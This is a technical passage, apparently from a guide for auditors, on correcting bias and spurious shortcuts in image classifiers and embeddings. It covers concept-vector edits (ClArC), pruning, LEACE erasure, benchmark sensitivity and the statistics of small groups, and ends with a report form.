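Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to correcting bias, but that can't explain the whole change in Gemma-3 12B. The largest average gap they report is 12 points. If two groups of equal size start 12 points apart and meet somewhere between their old rates, the overall rate moves by at most 6 points. It moved by 13.5 points, so the edit must have made the model more lenient towards both Black and white candidates. An auditor should therefore report each group's acceptance rate before and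 after an edit, because the gap alone doesn't show whether both rates have risen.

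## Correcting an image classifier with a concept vector

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in hiring decisions by moving every activation vector to the same point along a race or gender direction. Researchers had already used this kind of edit to make image classifiers ignore spurious attributes such as watermarks. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) made the edit part of a framework called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC).

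The framework's three main methods start from a concept activation vector (CAV) for the attribute. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the attribute to examples that lack it and retrains the network. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the attribute from the activations whenever the network makes a prediction. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), a later addition, fine-tunes the network with a penalty for responding to the attribute.

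### Removing or adding the attribute

P-ClArC inserts an extra step after one of the network's layers. Let a be the layer's activations, v the CAV scaled to length 1, and z a reference point. The step outputs

a′ = a − (v · a − v · z) v

The reference point is the average activation vector of examples without the attribute, so every input ends up with as much of the attribute as those examples have on average. Take a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), activations of (2, 1) and a reference of (1, 0). The activations' component along the CAV is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and the reference's is 0.6. The step therefore subtracts 1.4 times the CAV:

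(2, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.16, −0.12)

The component along the CAV is now 0.6, and the components orthogonal to it are unchanged. However, the activation of −0.12 could cause a problem. If the activations are taken after a ReLU, no image can produce a negative value, so the next layer receives an input unlike any in its training.

A-ClArC uses the same formula, but its reference point is the average for examples that have the attribute. If that average is (3, 2), its component along the CAV is 3.4, and the activations move to (2.84, 2.12). The network still associates the attribute with one class, so until it is retrained it would favour that class for every input. Retraining corrects this because an attribute that every example has doesn't help predict the label. Anders and colleagues chose to add the attribute partly because removing it from an image can be impossible, as when an opaque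 watermark destroys the pixels underneath.

The choice of reference point matters most when neither value of the attribute is neutral. The toy bird classifier computes A + 2(B − C), where B − C is 2 for any lake and −2 for any forest. If the auditor treats water as the attribute and uses forest images as the reference, P-ClArC fixes B − C at −2. The score becomes A − 4, and the classifier calls every bird in the example a landbird. If the reference is the average of lakes and forests, B − C is 0, the score is A, and all four answers are right. Anders and colleagues mention a similar average as an alternative reference. Unless the auditor plans to fine-tune the later layers, the average is the safer choice for gender, since no photograph shows a person "without" a gender.

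P-ClArC also assumes that every other concept lies at right angles to the CAV. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) describes how this assumption can fail in a classifier that recognises horses by the striped hurdles they jump over. Removing the hurdle direction may also weaken the network's representation of stripes, which it needs to tell zebras from horses. To avoid this, Reactive ClArC applies the projection only when a chosen condition is met, such as the network predicting "horse" or a detector finding a hurdle.

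For several attributes at once, they replace the formula with

a′ = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

where the columns of V are the CAVs and z is the average for examples with none of the attributes. The inverse corrects for overlap between CAVs. Without it, the step would subtract any shared part more than once.

In tests on images of skin and artificial birds, Bareeva and colleagues found that the condition reduced the damage from the correction while keeping the network's reliance on the spurious attribute low. The condition suits watermarks better than protected attributes, because a correction applied only to photographs of men would process men and women differently, and the auditor would have to justify that.

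### Penalising sensitivity

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, developed RR-ClArC partly because A-ClArC and P-ClArC can't correct one class and leave the others alone. RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network to minimise

loss = classification loss + λ (∇[m · f(a)] · v)²

Here f(a) is the list of class scores that the rest of the network computes from the activations, m gives each class a weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in round brackets is the directional derivative that TCAV uses. If the gradient is (0.5, 1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), the derivative is 1.1 and the penalty is 1.21λ. Fine-tuning could reduce the penalty to zero by changing the gradient to (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the CAV.

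To correct a single class, the auditor gives it a weight of 1 and every other class a weight of 0. To correct all classes, Dreyer and colleagues set each weight to 1 or −1 at random for every image. This works better than setting every weight to 1, which would give no penalty to an attribute that raised one class score and lowered another by the same amount. The auditor has to freeze the layers up to and including the CAV's layer during fine-tuning, because otherwise the attribute's direction could drift away from the CAV.

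In one test case, a hair-colour classifier trained on CelebA used shirt collars as evidence against blond hair, because many of the dark-haired men in the photographs wore suits. Adding a penalty on the direction that represents collars addresses this without requiring anyone to outline collars in the images.

The correction can reduce accuracy on clean images. Pahde and colleagues applied RR-ClArC to a ResNet-18 that relied on a timestamp in skin images. With a pattern CAV, accuracy rose from 54% to 73% on images with the timestamp but fell from 84% to 76% on clean images. With a support vector machine's filter, it was 59% on images with the timestamp and 82% on clean images. The pattern CAV, the more accurate vector, thus removed more of the bias but also lowered accuracy on clean images more.

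### Which labels and which layer

All three methods need a sample of images labelled for whether they show the attribute, but nobody has to mark where it appears. Delzer and Bender recommend computing the CAV from images of a single class, because if most of the blond people in a dataset are women, a "male" vector computed from the whole dataset will point partly towards dark hair. This approach requires at least one class to contain images both with and without the attribute. The auditor also needs labelled validation images to choose the settings, and this requirement is harder to meet.

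There is no reliable rule for choosing the layer. Dreyer and colleagues always used the last convolutional layer, where they expected concepts to be best separated. Pahde and colleagues expect simple attributes, such as colours, to be clearest in early layers and more abstract ones in late layers. Delzer and Bender tried P-ClArC at 13 positions in a ResNet-18. For background brightness, the best position was right after the first convolutional layer, as Pahde and colleagues would expect. For gender, the best position was the fourth in one version of the dataset and the sixth in another, and the last few positions were among the worst. An auditor will therefore probably need to try several layers.

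### A comparison with very little data

In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC under conditions that might occur in medicine, with few images and a very strong correlation. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial) | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
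| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast, which differs by hospital |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle |

The first four datasets each have two versions, and each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has the attribute and 98% of the other class lacks it. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly and 98% of the other lacks the attribute. Each minority group has 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles was too small to resample, so it was used unchanged. Its correlation is weaker, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

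They trained one ResNet-18 on each of the nine versions and tried to correct it with five methods. Three of these don't use a CAV:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), the last-layer retraining mentioned earlier, fits new weights for the prediction layer on equal numbers of images from every group.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the training method of Sagawa and colleagues, gives more weight to groups on which the network has a high loss. Strong regularisation discourages the network from simply memorising the smallest groups. Delzer and Bender used it to retrain the finished networks.
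- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) creates new training images. An image generator alters a photograph until the network changes its answer, and a teacher judges whether the right answer has really changed. If it hasn't, the new image joins the training data with its original label.

For example, the generator might make the watermark on a photograph of an unsmiling person more opaque until the network classifies the person as smiling. The teacher labels the altered image "not smiling", and it is added to the training data, which lacked unsmiling faces with bold watermarks.

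The main measure was average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. The table shows this figure for each uncorrected network, followed by the change in percentage points with each method. The methods that need attribute labels received correct ones.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
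| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
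| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5% | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |
| Average change | – | +4.2 | +6.6 | +10.6 | +14.3 | +19.4 |

P-ClArC and Group DRO both raised average group accuracy in all nine cases, with P-ClArC raising it more on average. The P-ClArC results include fine-tuning of the layers after the projection, so they don't measure the projection's effect alone. CFKD came first in six cases. It made no difference on asymmetric Camelyon17. Delzer and Bender couldn't work out why, because judging whether an altered tissue image is realistic takes an expert.

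CFKD also had access to a teacher's judgement, while the other methods saw only the biased images and their labels. In practice the teacher would be a person, but here it was a second network that had learned the task properly from balanced data. This network is a fair stand-in for a competent expert, though the comparison is then partly between the biased data alone and the same data with an expert's help.

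### Why projection barely helped with gender

On symmetric CelebA Blond, P-ClArC raised average group accuracy only from 72.7% to 74.4%, and nearly all of that gain came from groups other than the worst one. The worst group's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 38.8%, which matches an increase from 63 to 64 correct answers among the 165 people in the smallest test group, evidently blond men.

RR-ClArC had almost the same average, 74.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy to 55.8%. Since the average of the four groups rose by only 1.8 points, the other three groups must have lost at least 10 points in total. An auditor who looked only at the average would have judged the two corrections equally good.

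Gender is hard to capture in one vector because, as Delzer and Bender point out, it shows in many features, such as beards, hairstyles, make-up and chin shape, none of which is conclusive alone. A vector based on eight people from the minority group may represent their individual features more than gender. The uncorrected network was also less biased than those for Squares or Smiling, which left less room for improvement, but this can't be the main explanation because CFKD reached 79.1% on the same data and 87.2% on the asymmetric version.

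### Choosing settings with two validation images

With two validation images in a minority group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A network that correctly classifies half of a minority group will get both images right a quarter of the time. Delzer and Bender compared well over a hundred combinations of settings for P-ClArC, so some were bound to look good by luck.

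This affected the results. For asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest with the projection at the first position, but the sixth position did best on the test images. On Follicles, the chosen version of P-ClArC used a CAV from a support vector machine and reached 76.6%. With a pattern CAV and otherwise the same settings, it would have reached 81.1%.

RR-ClArC was affected more because it has more settings, and small changes to them could have drastic effects. Group DRO and DFR have few settings, so their results probably depended less on this kind of luck. Delzer and Bender trained only one network per dataset, so gaps of a point or two between methods mean little.

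### Finding the groups with SpRAy

So far the methods had correct attribute labels, which auditors often lack. Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by the reasons for the network's predictions:

1. For each image, make a heat map of the pixels behind the prediction. The usual technique starts from the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels.
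2. Compute the similarity of every pair of heat maps, for example as exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones.
3. Use these similarities to place the images on a plot, so that images with similar heat maps lie close together.
4. Look for clusters, and have a person decide what the network relied on in each.

The heat maps can also come from a hidden layer, which helps when two attributes occupy the same pixels. For datasets with many classes, Anders and colleagues rank the classes by how clearly their clusters separate, so a person can inspect the most suspicious ones first.

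SpRAy labelled the artificial squares almost perfectly. It did much worse on symmetric Smiling, where only 6 of the 30 unsmiling faces it placed in the bold-watermark group belonged there. For CelebA Blond, it produced no usable gender labels in either version, and the plots often grouped the photographs by background colour instead. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour happened to correlate with hair colour in their small sample. If so, SpRAy may have found a real cue that nobody was looking for, much as Vitry and colleagues did when their flagged concepts included dark or coloured backgrounds.

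Even the successes took a lot of manual work, because clustering programs almost never found the right groups and the researchers had to draw the boundaries by hand. They already knew which attribute they were looking for, and an auditor without that knowledge would probably do worse.

SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine cases. With these labels, P-ClArC improved all five networks, although some of the labels were poor. RR-ClArC was less reliable. On symmetric Smiling, its average group accuracy dropped from 68.7% with correct labels to 57.0% with SpRAy's labels. On Follicles, it dropped from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is lower than the uncorrected network's accuracy.

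### Was the test fair to DFR?

DFR gained only 4.2 points on average, but this is weak evidence of how well last-layer retraining works with adequate data. Its inventors recommend using images that the network hasn't seen in training. Delzer and Bender instead took 32 images from the training set, eight per group, so that every method would have the same data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly with a loss close to zero, so retraining had almost nothing to correct.

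DFR had more data on Follicles, with 372 images, of which the network initially got 81.6% right. Average group accuracy rose by 10.2 points to 82.7%, only 1.2 points behind CFKD and ahead of both ClArC methods. Follicles also has a weaker correlation, so the number of images may not fully explain the result. The high worst-group accuracies for last-layer retraining that Vitry and colleagues cite also come from much larger datasets.

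The shortage of data explains only part of DFR's results. On asymmetric Camelyon17, DFR came first with only 32 images, although P-ClArC was just 0.3 points behind. On symmetric Squares, where DFR gained one point, more images might not have helped much. The uncorrected network made almost no use of the small square's brightness, so its last layer may have contained little useful information to reweight.

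A fairer test would set aside some minority images before training the network, but with only ten available, this would leave even fewer for training and validation. The study is therefore good evidence that DFR is a poor choice when an auditor has only a few minority images and the network has already memorised them, but not that concept vectors are better in general.

### Extracting a less biased subnetwork

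Pruning, which removes units from a network, offers another way to correct it without changing the weights that remain. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, introduced a method called Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), which learns which units to remove. It gives each unit a number m that starts at zero. If m is negative, the unit outputs 0, and otherwise it works as before. Training adjusts only these numbers, which for the CelebA network meant 3,840 numbers instead of 11.2 million weights. It minimises

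loss = weighted classification loss + γ I(b̂, b)

Here b is the attribute, b̂ is a small extra classifier's prediction of the attribute from the pruned network's last hidden layer, and I is their mutual information, which is zero if the predictions reveal nothing about the attribute. The extra classifier keeps training throughout, so that pruning can't lower I just by making the classifier out of date.

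The weighting makes up for the shortage of unusual images. With two classes and a 98% correlation, each typical image gets a weight of 1 / (2 × 0.98) = 0.51 and each unusual one gets 1 / (2 × 0.02) = 25, so the two groups have the same total weight.

On CelebA hair colour classification, with gender as the spurious attribute, BISE raised accuracy on an unbiased test set from 76.5% to about 90% while removing about two thirds of the network's parameters. In a separate test on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, removing random units or those with the smallest weights never improved on the original network. BISE's improvement therefore comes from its choice of which units to remove rather than from pruning itself.

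Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the weighting. On the digits, accuracy was 88.9% before pruning, 96.0% with the weighting alone and 96.1% with both parts of the loss. The mutual information term mainly made the pruned network smaller. BISE's mask also gives little information about where the bias was. It removes most of the network without labeling the units, and many of the removed units may have had nothing to do with gender.

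BISE normally needs attribute labels for the training set. De Moura Matos and colleagues also tried a version without them, which trains a second network for one epoch and uses its predictions as the labels. This version relies on the observation that networks tend to learn spurious attributes first. It still reached 87.5% accuracy on CelebA.

BISE can work only if the network already contains a good subnetwork. When 99.7% of the digits had their usual background colour, pruning raised accuracy from 66.1% to 90.8%. At 99.9%, the original network was no better than chance, with an accuracy of 10.0%. Pruning raised this only to 15.7%, and fine-tuning the pruned network then raised it to 60.5%. BISE also helped little when the digits had two spurious background colours, raising average accuracy from 58.2% to 60.3% without fine-tuning.

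These CelebA results aren't comparable with those of Delzer and Bender, whose networks had only eight training images per minority group. The full CelebA training set has far more blond men.

### When to use a vector, pruning or better data

Correcting with a concept vector is a good first choice when the attribute is simple, such as a watermark or a colour cast, and retraining the whole network is impractical. P-ClArC takes the least computation to try. Delzer and Bender computed most CAVs in seconds and usually finished fine-tuning within two minutes. RR-ClArC can achieve more, and can correct a single class, but it is worth using only if the auditor has enough validation images to choose its settings. If the attribute is legitimate evidence for some classes, correcting only the affected class is safer than applying the projection to every input.

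Pruning makes more sense when the training set is large, one known attribute causes the problem, and a smaller network would be useful anyway. It suits an auditor who wants a better classifier and doesn't need to know which units carried the bias.

For a complex attribute such as gender, the results favour improving the data. CFKD was the only method that clearly raised average group accuracy on both versions of CelebA Blond, and it did so by adding generated images. It can work even when a minority group has no images, if someone can judge the generated ones. Where real photographs of the missing group are available, collecting them avoids the need for an image generator and the risk of unrealistic images.

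The first new images should probably go into the validation set. If a network classifies half of a group correctly, an accuracy estimate from two images has a standard error of 35 percentage points. With 100 images, the standard error is 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish a correction that works from one that scored well by chance.

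## Checking whether the bias is gone

If the gap between men and women narrows after an auditor projects gender out of a layer, the auditor still has to test separately for four possible problems. The gap may widen again when somebody retrains the last layer, if the activations still contain gender in some other form. It may have narrowed only on the test photographs, or only because another group now does worse. If the groups are small, it may have narrowed by chance.

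### Gender left behind in word embeddings

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a word's gender bias as its embedding's component along the direction from "she" to "he". They then set this component to zero for all words except those gendered by definition, such as "mother", so the other words had no bias by this measure.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the edited embeddings of the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male-biased and half female-biased, and clustered them into two groups without using gender labels. The groups matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 strongly biased words correctly predicted the direction of gender bias for 88.9% of 4,000 others.

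The edit changes how close "nurse" is to "she", but leaves it close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Suppose each word's embedding has two numbers, the first for gender and the second for the kind of work. "Nurse" is (−1, 2), "receptionist" is (−1, 1.5) and "engineer" is (1, −2). After the edit, the first number is always 0, but the sign of the second still separates the stereotypically female jobs from the stereotypically male one, and a program that sorts résumés could learn to use that sign.

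These were the most biased words in the vocabulary, so recovery would be less accurate for ordinary words. Even so, an auditor can't check a correction by measuring bias along the direction it removed, because that measurement will be zero even if bias remains elsewhere.

### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a linear classifier can learn nothing about an attribute exactly when every group has the same average activations. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average. If the averages are the same, no choice of weights gives a lower loss than answering the same for everyone. (This holds for convex losses, which include the usual ones.)

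LEACE is the smallest linear edit that makes the averages equal. For an attribute with two groups, it works out as

x′ = x − [f · (x − μ) / (f · d)] d

Here μ is the overall average, d is the difference between the group averages, and f is d multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. In the terms used earlier for concept activation vectors, f is the filter and d is the pattern. LEACE measures the attribute with f and subtracts it along d.

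In the earlier two-unit layer, the concept raises unit 1 by 1 and brightness affects both units. If the group averages are (1, 0) and (0, 0), then μ is (0.5, 0), d is (1, 0) and f points along (1, −0.8). For an image with activations (2, 1), the expression in square brackets is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so the image moves to (1.3, 1). Both group averages move to (0.5, 0). Ordinary projection along d would set unit 1 to 0.5 for every image and lose its information about brightness. LEACE keeps the part of that information that unit 2 can predict, and its average squared change is about half that of ordinary projection.

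Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on Bias in Bios, using text vectors from BERT. The typical gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the occupation classifier to the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

### Leakage within a class

The gap can return because LEACE equalises the averages of all women and all men, whereas the gap in true positive rate is measured between women and men in the same occupation. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. A score of 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon would average 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, but LEACE makes these averages equal. If the score still separates nurses from surgeons by 1 point within each gender, men must score 0.6 points higher than women in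 the same job for the overall averages to match.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the label and the attribute are associated, any edit that equalises the averages both overall and within each class also removes the linear signal for the label.

They then tested how much information LEACE leaves in practice, using 85 pairs of CelebA attributes and four image models. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This result is mathematically guaranteed, so it doesn't show how well LEACE works on new data. On photographs of new people, linear probes reached 0.54–0.55 and small neural networks reached 0.86–0.90.

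A nonlinear probe can recover gender when a linear probe cannot. For example, if a unit outputs −1 and 1 equally often for women and always 0 for men, both groups average 0, so logistic regression learns a weight of zero. A network that can square the output separates the groups perfectly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

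He and colleagues also studied X-rays in which the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, the best probe scored 0.804, which is lower than the diagnosis alone. But a probe tested among images with the same diagnosis scored 0.771, well above chance, so the activations still contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis.

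LEACE also lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that equalises the averages within each diagnosis lowered it only to 0.865 and left about as much information about the tube as LEACE did (0.767). This variant is more natural when the auditor's fairness measure compares people in the same class, as the gap in true positive rates does.

Proxies such as hair length remain after gender is erased. Erasure only shifts the hair-length signal so that its average is the same for women and men. A classifier can still treat long hair as evidence for "blond", which makes it more likely to miss blond people whose hair is short for their gender.

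An auditor should train new linear and nonlinear probes on the corrected activations and test them within each class on people the probes weren't trained on. Refitting the final classifier also shows whether the gap returns.

### Single coordinates or a subspace?

SFID, a method for models such as CLIP, ranks the numbers in a model's output vector by how much they help a classifier predict an attribute. It then replaces only the top-ranked numbers with their averages over images on which the classifier was unsure.

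Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, replaced 100 of the 512 coordinates in CLIP's image vectors this way. A linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell only from 94.7% to 94.0%. The choice of coordinates also depended on the dataset, since only 40 of the top 100 for gender were shared by two photo datasets.

They also argue that attributes share coordinates, so removing one attribute damages the others. Of the top 100 coordinates for gender, 37 were also in the top 100 for race and 31 were in the top 100 for age. Race and age shared 20. Two random sets of 100 would share about 20, so there is modest evidence that gender overlaps unusually with race and age, and none that race and age overlap unusually with each other.

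The paper's own method, SPD, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats both steps on what remains. The removed directions span a subspace. SPD then moves every image to the same point along these directions, as P-ClArC does with several concept vectors. For this point, SPD uses the average of the images on which a classifier was unsure.

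The probe's accuracy for gender was 92.9% after SPD removed one direction, 67.7% after five and 59.3% after ten. Accuracy for race and age barely changed. But removing ten directions for age also cut accuracy for gender to 55.5%.

This is strong evidence against editing single coordinates, but weaker evidence that gender is encoded along several directions. Each round removes the direction a classifier uses, which may leave much of the difference between the group averages in place. LEACE, by contrast, removes all linear information about a two-group attribute by editing along one direction, at least on the data used to fit it.

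SPD removes information more thoroughly than SFID, but this made little difference to predictions. In one CLIP model, the average difference between groups in how often the model predicted each occupation fell from 11.6 to 9.9 with SPD and to 10.2 with SFID. The standard deviations were about 0.8, so the two results are hard to tell apart. An auditor therefore has to measure both how much information remains and how much the predictions change.

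### When the test photographs are biased

Even a measured change in predictions may reflect something other than gender. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, examined four collections of photographs that researchers use to measure gender bias. They trained classifiers to predict a person's gender from only one part of the image, with equal numbers of women and men:

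| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy across the four collections (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|
| List of objects in the image | 71–81% |
| Background, with the person blacked out | 58–66% |
| Colours, from an image shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels | 56–68% |
| Lighting | 50–60% |

The blacked-out area still shows the person's position and size in the picture, so the background figure may reflect these as well as the background.

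Hirota and colleagues tested how much these features affect measured bias. They asked models questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and measured the difference in "yes" answers between photographs of men and women. They then altered the photographs without changing the apparent gender. Hiding 10% of the objects changed the measured bias of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 20.1% on average. Slightly blurring the backgrounds in one collection changed it by 166%. Changes in lighting, which is only weakly related to gender, usually had an effect of less than 10%.

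Hiding objects also moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased in one comparison, so such rankings are a poor basis for choosing a model.

The percentages can exaggerate the problem because they are relative to the original gap. A gap that grows from 1 percentage point to 2.5 has changed by 150%, but by only 1.5 percentage points. How well a feature predicted gender explained only about 10% of the variation in these shifts for models that answer questions, and 29% for models like CLIP. Some of the shifts may reflect models' sensitivity to altered images.

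Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a photo collection free of features, such as backgrounds, that affect the bias score. They recommend reporting a model's sensitivity to these features alongside that score. To test a correction, the auditor can measure the bias gap before and after it on both the original and the altered photographs. If blurring the background changes the gap more than the correction did, the auditor can't conclude that the correction reduced the bias.

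### How removing one cue can hurt another group

*A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) warns that correcting one shortcut can make a network rely more on others. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that a network's accuracy on a group can fall even if its reliance on the other shortcuts stays the same.

Suppose a bird classifier adds 1 point for the right bird, adds 2 if the background is the usual one for that bird and subtracts 2 if it isn't, and adds or subtracts 1.5 for a watermark in the same way. It is right when the total is above 0:

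| Photograph | Original score | Background ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background and watermark | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Unusual watermark only | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Unusual background only | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Both unusual | −2.5 | −0.5 |

Ignoring the background helps the group with the lowest score, but the classifier now misclassifies birds with an unusual watermark. It had classified them correctly only because the background outweighed the watermark.

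Alavi found the same pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on a version of Waterbirds with watermarks. When training removed the network's reliance on the background, its accuracy on birds with only an unusual watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. When training removed its reliance on the watermark instead, its accuracy on birds with only an unusual background fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% in the first case and to 85.8% in the second, so an auditor who reported only that figure would have missed both losses. Correcting both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

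A correction that helps one class can also harm another. Ablating heads in CLIP improved results for female doctors but lowered accuracy on nurses. *BiasEdit* (2026) compares bias-correction methods on CelebA photographs in which both gender and age predicted smiling. Two of the seven earlier methods had lower worst-group accuracy than the uncorrected network's 46.9%, and one of them reached only 34.8%.

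In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four corrections on ten language models and found that reducing one kind of bias often increased others or made the models less coherent. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that one way of choosing features reduced gender and race bias by 6–34% but increased education bias by 75.5%.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites a study in which correcting one attribute reduced fairness for others in 57.5% of scenarios on average. This figure is less alarming than it looks. Even if corrections had no effect on other attributes, random variation alone would make the result slightly worse about half the time, so the size of each change matters more than its direction.

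Reporting results for each attribute separately can also hide a problem. Suppose there are four equally large groups, with accuracy of 90% for young women and older men and 60% for older women and young men. Accuracy is then 75% for women, men, young people and older people alike. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that correcting for gender alone may disadvantage men who care for relatives or women who don't. An auditor should therefore report results for every combination of class and group that the data allow.

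### How little a small group can show

Dividing people into more groups makes each group smaller. In a group of 20, one changed prediction moves accuracy by 5 percentage points. Suppose a correction raises the number of correct predictions from 12 to 15, or from 60% to 75%. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 39–78% before and 53–89% after, so they overlap widely.

Because the same 20 people appear in both tests, counting the predictions that changed is more informative. For example, five might go from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 45% of the time. Even three improvements and no losses would give a p-value of 0.25. With no losses, the auditor would need six improvements, a gain of 30 percentage points in accuracy, to get below 0.05.

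Searching for the worst group also risks finding one that scored low by chance. If a model is truly 75% accurate for each of 40 groups of 20 people, at least one group will score 55% or lower about four times out of five. An auditor who singles out a group for its low score therefore needs to test the model on a second sample from that group.

Test items can be scarce too. Chand and colleagues had 976 items on race but only 78 on religion. The standard error of a score near 50% is 1.6 percentage points with 976 items and 5.7 with 78, so a side effect on religious bias has to be much larger to be detectable.

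Retraining adds another source of variation. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that predict students' answers, compares corrected and uncorrected models on the same resampled students. Giving some students more weight in training changed the fairness measure by at most 0.0014, while training with a different random seed could change it by about 0.003. If a correction involves retraining, the auditor should repeat the retraining with several seeds.

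### A report form

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Its definition, the source of the labels, and why the model should not rely on it. Name any class for which it may be legitimate evidence. |
| Probe data | The source, the number of examples in each class and group, and what else differs between the groups. Add the result with a second source. |
| Components | The layer and the units, direction, heads or features changed, with the method and data used to find them. |
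| Controls | The effect of changing many random sets from the same layers, and the effect on unrelated attributes. For an autoencoder, add the effect of reconstruction alone. For retraining, add the spread between seeds. |
| Results by group | One row for each combination of class and group, as in the table below. Repeat for attributes that the correction did not target. |
| Sensitivity of the test | The gap before and after the correction when objects are hidden or backgrounds blurred. |
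| Accuracy cost | Overall accuracy and accuracy for each class, before and after, with the share of people who receive each answer. |
| Remaining information | Scores of new linear and nonlinear probes on new people, overall and within each class. Add the gap after refitting the final classifier. |

The first row of the group table shows the example of 20 people:

| Class and group | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | 95% interval after |
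|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, older women | 20 | 12 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 53–89% |
| | | | | | | |
| | | | | | | |
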